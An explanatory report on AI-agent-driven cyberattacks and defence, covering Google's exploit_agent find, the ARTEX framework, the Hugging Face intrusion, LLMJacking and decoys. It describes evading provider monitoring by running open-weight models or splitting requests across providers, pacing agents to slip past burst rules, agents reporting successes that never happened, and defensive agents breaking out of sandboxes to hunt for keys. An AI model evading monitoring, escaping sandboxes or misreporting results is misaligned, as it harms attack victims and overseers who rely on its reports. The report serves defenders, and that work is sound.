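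| Point | Standing |
|---|---|
| The server held a framework of several agents, connected to commercial and locally run models | Observed |
| It also held data stolen from victims, and scripts for guessing passwords and keeping access to hacked websites | Observed |
| The framework wrote and ran exploits with no person involved in those stages | Google's conclusion from what it found |
| The operator was interested in French media, entertainment and education websites | Inferred from data about the victims |
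| An exploit written by the framework led to the theft of the data | Not established |
| Who the operator was, and how many organisations they attacked | Not disclosed |

The most important gap is the lack of proof that the framework was used to steal the data. According to a comment in a configuration file, the model keys were for a pilot of exploit_agent, so the operator may have been trying out the framework while breaking into websites by older methods. The scripts on the server would have been enough for some of those break-ins.

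The Russian comments are weak evidence of who the operator was. One comment, which NTN24 translated into Spanish, told the reader to enter the keys "here, not in the chat". That sounds like a coding assistant's advice to its user. If so, the comments show the language someone used with a chatbot, not where that person worked.

Kumari's article describes the case as the first observed cyberattack of its kind, which claims slightly more than the evidence supports. Google found stolen data alongside a system built to attack without help, but has not publicly linked the data to an attack by that system. The November finding need not contradict the September one, because it covers only two stages of an intrusion. According to Coin Insider's *Google Warns of Increasingly Autonomous AI-Powered Cyberattacks*, Google distinguished it from attacks that are autonomous throughout. OKDIARIO reports that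 Google expects fully autonomous attacks within three to six months, so by Google's account they had not yet happened.

### Open-weight models and divided work

Providers can filter and search only what passes through their own systems, so they have no account to ban when someone runs an open-weight model on private hardware. Techzine reports that a group linked to China, which Google calls UNC6508, runs open-weight models on machines it has broken into, specifically to avoid monitoring by commercial providers.

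How much this matters depends on what open-weight models can do. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a joint British and American government assessment of Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026. In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, the model reached step 17 on average and finished once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models finished six or seven times in ten. Given 41 recent flaws in a browser component, it never used one to run code of its own choosing, whereas the best closed models did so with about 20. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

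The closed models' practical advantage may be smaller than the large gap in these scores suggests, because the testers had switched off those models' safeguards. A criminal who rents a closed model has to get around its filters, while one who downloads Kimi K3 gets all the capability the test measured.

Attackers also divide work among providers, so that each sees only part of it. According to Help Net Security, a second group linked to China used a tool to switch between Claude, Gemini and Codex as it wrote exploits and deceptive emails and fixed errors. A provider that received only the requests to fix errors would have had little reason to suspect misuse, although it might have found more by searching its records after a tip from another provider.

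The harness and the model can come from different companies too. The security company GreyNoise found that the PaperCut attacker used OpenAI's Codex harness with a DeepSeek model. A harness such as Codex runs on the user's own computer and can send its requests to another company's model. OpenAI's classifiers only check requests to OpenAI's models, so they would not have checked the requests to DeepSeek's. GreyNoise counted at least 440 compromised servers at 395 organisations in 48 countries, NDTV reports. Researchers at Unit 42, part of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found another attacker who used several AI platforms but relied mainly on DeepSeek for the attack itself.

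### Stolen accounts

A thief who uses a real customer's account benefits from that customer's good record. Google calls the theft of cloud accounts for their AI access "LLMJacking". Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, handled several cases in 2026, in finance, retail, transport and technology. In some cases, fraudulent charges passed $100,000 in a day, and in the worst case they totaled $1 million before anyone stopped the abuse. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost per run on Zero Energy, $100,000 would pay for nearly 600 runs. The public version of that model might well refuse such work, but the comparison gives an idea of how much computing one theft can provide.

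Thieves resell this access through underground shops called LLM mixers for $0.10 to $25 per million tokens. According to IT-Administrator's *Google warnt*, the shops route their customers' requests through a pool of stolen credentials. This undermines monitoring by account, because one buyer's requests may be spread over many accounts, and each account may carry requests from many buyers as well as its rightful owner. Some buyers may not know which model they are using. ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks* describes a toolkit that was sold as custom-made for attackers but ran on public models, including Gemini.

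Thieves who use stolen access heavily are easier to notice. In one case Mandiant handled, a network of hijacked computers used leaked credentials to make millions of requests in about 24 hours before someone revoked them. An automatic spending limit would have stopped many of the costliest thefts earlier, without anyone judging what the requests were for. It would do little against a possibly more dangerous thief who uses a large company's key sparingly.

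Techzine reports that the average price of an AI account doubled in 2026. This could mean that more criminals want access, or that providers are closing stolen accounts faster and making them scarce. The price alone can't show whether providers' defences are improving.

### Which attackers appear in threat reports

Threat reports describe only the attackers who were caught, and these may differ from the rest. Google found exploit_agent and the store of 23,800 secrets on servers left open to the internet. Unit 42 learned the methods of the attacker it studied because that attacker's agent had accidentally published its own files. An attacker who avoided these mistakes would probably have remained unknown, or been known only through the damage.

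If investigators find 40% of 50 careless operations and 2% of 50 careful ones, they will report 20 careless operations and one careful one. Readers could easily conclude that nearly all attackers who use AI are careless.

One of Google's more reassuring findings is that the attack frameworks "trade stealth for velocity" and leave recognisable traces. This is plausible, because an agent that tries many things quickly will generate a lot of traffic. But Google would have reached the same conclusion if quiet operations existed and nobody had found them. *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026) also describes campaigns that left distinct traces, but its evidence has the same limitation, so its agreement with Google is weaker support than it seems.

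The misuse a company finds also depends on where it looks. Google Threat Intelligence Group says its May report drew on Mandiant's investigations, Gemini and Google's own research. Google can therefore observe misuse of Gemini directly, but it sees misuse of Claude mostly when an investigation turns it up, so a large number of Gemini cases in a report doesn't show that criminals prefer Gemini.

The companies that publish these reports also have something to sell. Google's *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026) presents the November findings together with the company's AI Threat Defense product, and Dekel and Fakterman's report opens with a list of related Palo Alto Networks products. For AI developers, an alarming case can also advertise a model's capabilities. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that some of the developers' warnings about dangerous models could be "Fear, Uncertainty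 and Doubt", publicity that works by frightening people.

Commercial interest is a reason to examine the claims but doesn't justify dismissing them. Google sells security products, yet it reported in September that it had not yet seen a fully autonomous pipeline. Anthropic disclosed in its account of GTG-1002 that attackers had fooled its own model. The incentive probably affects headlines and forecasts more than basic facts. For instance, Google's figures show zero-day exploits rising from an average of eight a month in 2025 to 22 in August 2026, but they don't show how many involved AI.

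Outsiders can check some claims more easily than others. The organisations that GreyNoise counted can examine their own PaperCut servers for signs of a break-in. Nobody outside Anthropic can readily check its estimate that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, because doing so would require seeing the attackers' full conversations with the model.

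## Detecting an attack by agents on one's own network

When no provider can stop an attacker's model, the organisation under attack has to notice the intrusion itself. Hugging Face had to do this in July 2026 and published an unusually full account of the incident.

### What Hugging Face noticed

Hugging Face uses a language model to search its security telemetry for events that deserve attention. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face discovered the intrusion when the system connected several of these events.

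The agents began stealing secrets on a Saturday, and Hugging Face shut them out on the Monday. Anzenna, a security vendor that reviewed which of Hugging Face's controls held, lists alert ranking among the failures. Hugging Face has since changed its system so that a severe alert pages someone within minutes on any day. This suggests that the early alerts existed but ranked too low to page anyone that weekend, a problem that more sensitive detection would not have solved.

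The agents' caution may also have made the intrusion look less urgent. Fortune (2026) reports that most of their actions failed, and that they asked the cloud service to simulate every destructive change instead of making it. A defender looking mainly for damage would have seen little. A long series of failed attempts from one account often gives warning before any damage appears.

The agents used methods familiar to defenders. Elastic (2026), which sells security software, matched each stage of the intrusion to detection rules it already offered. This suggests that Hugging Face didn't need a new kind of detector to see the attack, though Elastic did the matching after the event and has an interest in the result. Detection rules also help only if somebody acts on their alerts.

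### Reconstructing 17,600 actions

*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a description of the forensic work from the technical timeline that Hugging Face published on 27 July. Investigators recovered about 17,600 actions that the agents took between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 UTC on 13 July, an average of 163 an hour. They found these actions in logs that the agents had left in an outside code sandbox, then matched them with records from Hugging Face's own servers.

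Hugging Face was lucky to have those outside logs. If the attacker had worked from a private server, Hugging Face would have had only its own records, which probably contained much less about the two days before the first theft. Even with both sets of logs, the timeline describes only one agent, whereas METR and Redwood Research later counted about 700.

The investigators grouped the actions into about 6,280 clusters of roughly three actions each. A person spending one minute on each action would need 293 hours to read everything, and one minute on each cluster would still take 105 hours, far too long during an emergency. Hugging Face gave the log to AI agents, which reconstructed the sequence of events, listed the credentials the attackers had touched and separated real damage from diversions. The company says this took hours instead of days.

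Hugging Face first tried commercial frontier models, but the providers' safeguards blocked its requests because the log was full of real attack commands and malicious code. It then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own computers, which also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company.

Hugging Face does not consider this an argument against safeguards on commercial models. It advises defenders to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* (2026) also warns defenders not to assume that their tools will accept real attack data. A vetted-access account with a commercial provider might work too, but only if the organisation arranges it in advance and is willing to send the data outside. A small organisation without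 suitable hardware could ask its forensic contractor which model the contractor uses.

### The FBI's alert on ARTEX

On 13 November the FBI warned that various attackers had been using ARTEX since at least August. A user gives ARTEX a target and an objective. One agent divides the objective into tasks, and other agents carry them out, according to Columbus Post's *Amazon Uncovers AI-Powered Cyberattack Campaign Targeting LiteLLM, Dify and Other AI Platforms* (2026).

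Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026) lists the affected sectors as finance, government, technology, defence, semiconductors, energy, healthcare, manufacturing, telecommunications and law. In South Korea, attackers stole about 67,000 people's personal information from financial institutions. The developer withdrew the original software in October, but copies and a commercial version still circulate.

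The FBI's best-known figure, under three hours from first targeting to privileged access, describes the fastest intrusions. IBTimes Australia's *FBI Sounds Alarm as Artex AI Hacking Tool Breaches Networks* (2026) reports that security experts cautioned against reading it as an average. It is still a sensible figure to plan for, because a defence quick enough for the fastest intrusions is also quick enough for slower ones.

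According to the FBI, ARTEX is especially good at finding neglected systems, such as supplier portals, old services and the servers behind mobile apps. Florian Roth of the security company Nextron Systems offers an explanation, reported by Help Net Security. Skilled attackers used to be scarce and concentrated on valuable targets, so obscure systems mostly faced routine scanning. Agents are cheap enough that attackers can use them to examine obscure systems closely too.

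Check Point, another security company, could see how this works from the attackers' side because the databases of ten ARTEX installations had been left open. IT-Online's *How autonomous agents are being carrying out attacks* (2026) reports that in one campaign against cryptocurrency targets, agents exchanged 400,791 messages over 292 objectives without further instructions from the operator. They recorded 230 findings but earned the attacker nothing, partly because they sometimes mistook a server's normal reply for a successful theft. The campaign is better evidence of how much agents can attempt than of how often they succeed. Across these installations, however, agents had exposed databases and cloud credentials, so a campaign can harm its victims even if it makes no money.

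The number of installations of an attack tool is a poor guide to the number of attackers. The scanning company Censys found 1,465 machines with an ARTEX console open to the internet, but about 650 of them were in two blocks of identically configured hosting, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ARTEX Offensive AI Tool Activity Far Exceeds Reported Campaigns* (2026). Some of the rest may belong to legitimate testers, and the count misses consoles behind firewalls.

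### The ConnectWise compromise

ConnectWise makes software that IT service companies use to manage their customers' systems. In October, attackers using ARTEX compromised the company's cloud backup service. They then tried to get into customers' Microsoft 365 environments using application identities, which are accounts that belong to software instead of people.

News reports disagree about how far the attackers got. The Vanguard USA writes that the compromise gave access to more than 2,250 customer environments. But the FBI's statement, quoted in News' *FBI warns hackers using AI-powered tool to automate cyberattacks worldwide* (2026), refers to "attempted authentication" against them, and IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks on Banks* (2026) stresses that these were not 2,250 confirmed breaches. The figure is best read as the number of organisations that had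 to check whether they had been breached.

Microsoft attributed the campaign to Storm-0940, a group aligned with the Chinese state. The FBI did not name a government, according to Soha's *FBI cảnh báo tin tặc lợi dụng công cụ AI ARTEX* (2026), a Vietnamese report on the alert.

This kind of attack is hard for a customer to spot because the login comes from an application the customer has chosen to trust. Multifactor authentication, which requires a person to give a second proof of identity, doesn't protect an account that no person uses. A defender has to know what each application normally does and notice when it signs in from a new place or gains new permissions.

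The FBI advised customers to search their logs back to at least 1 October, 43 days before the alert. An organisation that kept logs for 30 days had already lost almost two weeks of the logs it needed to search.

### CISA's alert

CISA's alert of 30 November covers ARTEX and similar frameworks, including Cairn, PentAGI, HexStrike and CyberStrikeAI. MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies* notes that CISA did not disclose how many incidents it had responded to or which federal agencies were affected. The alert shows that these attacks are reaching important targets, but not how common they are.

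According to CISA, AI agents change the speed and scale of attacks but not the techniques. Existing rules for spotting stolen passwords or new administrators are therefore still worth having, but assumptions about how long staff have to respond become outdated.

Some organisations would not detect the old techniques, however fast or slowly they were used. CISA sent its own staff to attack two critical infrastructure organisations that had asked for a test. *CISA Rolls Out Red Team Advisory to Sharpen Cyber Defense Practices* (Bennet, 2026) reports that at one of them the testers gained higher privileges and spread to further systems, and the security team never flagged them. The other organisation caught and isolated the first attempt. Two organisations that volunteered are too few to show what is typical, but the first would gain little from responding faster until it could detect such attacks.

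### Traces that agents leave

Amazon Web Services (AWS) observed an entire attack, apparently by an AI agent, on a decoy server offering tools for AI agents. According to Computertrends' *Útoky na AI systémy rostou nejrychleji, útočníci nasazují autonomní agenty* (2026), a Czech report on the study, the attacker took 94 actions in 12.7 minutes. It picked out the tool that supplied cloud credentials within 348 milliseconds of reading the tools' descriptions, and tested the credentials within ten seconds. It then tried five ways of getting data out, changing its approach after each failure.

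About a quarter of the attacker's actions came less than half a second after the previous one, and the longest pauses, of 30 to 68 seconds, came when the attacker changed strategy. A fixed script could have acted as quickly but could not have used unfamiliar tools. A person would have needed hours to understand the tools and would probably have made a typing error, but the decoy recorded none. AWS was still only moderately confident that the attacker was an autonomous agent.

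A burst can also appear in a single kind of request. Columbus Post reports that the internet company Cloudflare investigated a case in which attackers used a stolen access token to request about 400 database copies within an hour. Cloudflare did not confirm whether the requests succeeded. The token had no rate limit. A limit of ten such requests an hour would have blocked about 390 of them, whether a person or an AI agent sent them.

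Public frameworks also produce recognisable traffic. Defenders can run a copy in a laboratory, record its scans and write detection rules from them. The FBI notes that ARTEX is noisy enough to set off alerts. But anyone can modify a public framework, so existing rules may miss a new version.

Bursts are even easier to remove, because an operator can tell an agent to wait between actions. For example, a rule might raise an alert after 20 actions in ten minutes. At its average pace, the attacker on the AWS decoy would have triggered that rule in under three minutes. If the same 94 actions were spread evenly over a day, one would occur about every 15 minutes and the rule would never fire.

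An attacker that works slowly gives up its speed advantage over any one defender but loses little overall, because it can attack hundreds of organisations in parallel. Bursts of activity are therefore useful mainly for detecting today's operators. Signs that don't depend on timing should stay useful for longer, such as one account trying many unrelated routes, or a password turning up on a machine that has never used it. Ordinary automation, such as backups and a company's own coding agents, also produces bursts, so defenders need a record of which programs are expected to work fast.

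### Decoys built for AI attackers

Decoys suit this kind of attacker because an agent that tries everything is likely to try the decoy too. According to Help Net Security, Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre recommends them for this reason, but ties the advice to the frameworks' "current preference for speed over stealth". The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, warns in a draft strategy paper that decoys will have to change as the frameworks do.

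Some decoys in Amazon's network imitated services that provide access to language models. Between 3 October and 5 November, ARTEX agents sent these decoys requests containing the agents' own working records, according to Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime*. Amazon could therefore read the operators' instructions, including which countries to attack, in what order, and how to grade stolen credentials.

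In the main campaign, the agents stole keys to AI services and used them to pay for the search for more. Amazon warned customers who might have been affected, but it could not verify everything the agents had recorded. Check Point found that ARTEX agents sometimes report successes that never happened. An organisation on the target list therefore has good reason to investigate but should not assume it was breached.

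NebuSec, a security company, built decoys that compromise the attacker's machine. @IT's *ARTEXを3分で陥落 AIハッカーを返り討ちにする“ハッカーほいほい”が有能過ぎた* (2026), a Japanese report, describes laboratory tests in which NebuSec's code ran on the attacking machine in 33 of 36 attempts. The decoys worked through files and tools that the agents used in their normal searches. In some cases, one agent recorded a warning about a dangerous file and another opened it anyway. All attempts to trick the agents with direct written instructions failed.

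NebuSec tested a particular version of ARTEX with decoys designed for it, so the success rate would probably be lower elsewhere. By 30 November, its public decoys, online since 15 November, had produced five verified sessions on attackers' machines, two of them from ARTEX. Most organisations should avoid this approach because breaking into an attacker's computer may be illegal, and the computer may belong to another victim, since some groups run their models on hijacked machines. A decoy that only raises an alert avoids both problems.

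### Where three hours go

The table compares the FBI's figure of under 180 minutes with the time an assumed response would take. The response times are illustrative, except for the one hour for approval. Roth says it can take that long to decide to shut down a production system.

| Step | Ordinary response (minutes) | Alert pages someone | Responder may also act without approval |
|---|---|---|---|
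| Attack begins; first suspicious trace appears | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Software raises an alert | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Alert waits in a queue | 60 | 5 | 5 |
| Analyst decides whether it is real | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| Manager approves containment | 60 | 60 | 5 |
| Staff cut off the attacker | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Total | 220 | 165 | 110 |

The ordinary response ends at least 40 minutes after the attacker has gained privileged access. Instant detection would save only ten minutes, so the response would still be too slow. Paging someone brings the total response time to just under three hours, and letting that person act without asking permission leaves a margin of about an hour.

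The waits in the queue and for approval are the steps to shorten first, because leaving an alert unread has no benefit, while an analyst who rushes the investigation will make more mistakes. In the five minutes left for approval in the last column, the responder can check that the case falls within rules the managers have already agreed.

The agents at Hugging Face took almost 13 hours to spread, so even the ordinary response might have contained them in time. The table assumes that this response takes just over three hours from alert to containment. It doesn't account for weekends, when an alert that pages nobody may wait until Monday.

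Attackers who hit several places at once make alerts wait longer. If four alerts reach one analyst together and each takes 45 minutes, the analyst won't open the last one for 135 minutes. The Cloud Security Alliance says that teams built to handle one incident now face attacks on several sites, and it counts this among the hardest gaps to close, along with approval chains that require a human signature. Its assessment draws partly on a private briefing with more than 800 heads of security.

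Some attacks leave no time for any of these steps. MeriTalk reports that Elastic found attackers used stolen credentials an average of eight minutes after the first infection. The attacker on the AWS decoy took under ten seconds. People can still prevent the later stages of such an attack, but only measures already in place can affect the first minutes.

### Which measures to take first

CISA stresses that no single defence is enough, but an organisation with few staff should start with the measures that work without anyone having to respond.

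1. **Removing and patching what attackers can reach.** An agent can't exploit a service that is no longer online. Roth wants every open port, add-on and outside connection to justify its existence, and the FBI recommends a list of all internet-facing applications, including old ones. Protection has to come before a system goes online. In 2026 half of AWS's new AI decoys had their first contact with an attacker within 107 minutes, compared with 19.5 hours two years earlier, according to Clubic's *Un agent IA a tenté de pirater un faux serveur d'AWS* (2026).
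2. **Phishing-resistant multifactor authentication.** The South Korean institutions that attackers breached lacked multifactor authentication altogether. It would have made stolen passwords much less useful there, though not the application identities in the ConnectWise case.
3. **Limited permissions and separated networks.** At Hugging Face, a restriction on one cloud account blocked every attempt to change anything, and a private connection kept the agents out of the main database. But a single shared credential carried full administrator rights, as noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) also reports. Giving each service its own short-lived credential would have limited what the agents could do with any one of them.
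4. **Authority to act at any hour.** CISA advises organisations to name the people who may contain an attack and to rehearse. This costs little, and in the example above it saves more time than any new detector.
5. **Logs in a separate, protected place.** CISA recommends watching them for bursts, disabled security tools and unusual outgoing traffic. Elastic found that two-thirds of security teams lose a full day each week combining data from separate tools, so bringing the logs together should also speed up the analyst's work.
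6. **Decoys.** They add little if nobody will respond to them.

Organisations also need to arrange outside help early. Legal 500's *FBI Warns Of AI-Driven Cyberattacks Operating At “Machine Speed”* (2026) warns that forensic companies may be unavailable when many organisations are attacked at once.

### Automatic containment and its mistakes

Software can cut off an attacker in seconds, but it will sometimes cut off a legitimate user instead. Whether that risk is acceptable depends mostly on what the software is allowed to do. Suppose letting an intrusion continue would cause $1 million of further harm. If isolating one computer over a false alarm costs $2,000, isolating it is worthwhile whenever the alert has more than a 0.2% chance of being real. If shutting down the main service over a false alarm costs $500,000, shutting it down is worthwhile only if that chance is above 33%.

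An alert with a 1% chance of being real therefore justifies isolating the computer but not stopping the service. Over 100 such alerts, the organisation would spend $198,000 on needless isolations and, if isolation works, prevent one loss of $1 million. Software should handle small, reversible actions, such as ending a session, revoking a token or isolating a machine. A person should decide on larger actions, such as taking several cloud services offline, as ConnectWise did.

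Revoking a credential is often better than blocking an address, because a revoked credential stops working from every address. The agents at Hugging Face worked through many short-lived sandboxes and moved their control channel between public services, so they would soon have been using a different address from the one blocked.

Attackers can also trigger automatic responses on purpose, so that the defender's own software locks out its staff. Capping the number of machines the software may isolate per hour limits this damage. But a fast-spreading intrusion would also reach the cap, so the software should page a person immediately when it gets there.

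Letting a defensive agent act without restrictions carries a further risk. Eric Brandwine, a vice president at AWS, told Computertrends that when given an impossible task, agents used in defence also start trying absurd things, such as breaking out of sandboxes and looking for more keys. A defender can get most of the speed of an unrestricted agent by letting a model recommend an action from a short fixed list and having ordinary software check that the action is allowed before carrying it out.

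Responding quickly can conflict with preserving evidence. Soha reports that the FBI wants organisations to preserve logs before revoking access, but without delaying urgent containment. With eight minutes or less to act, nobody can both preserve logs and revoke access by hand. An organisation that already copies its logs to a separate system can revoke access immediately and lose little evidence.
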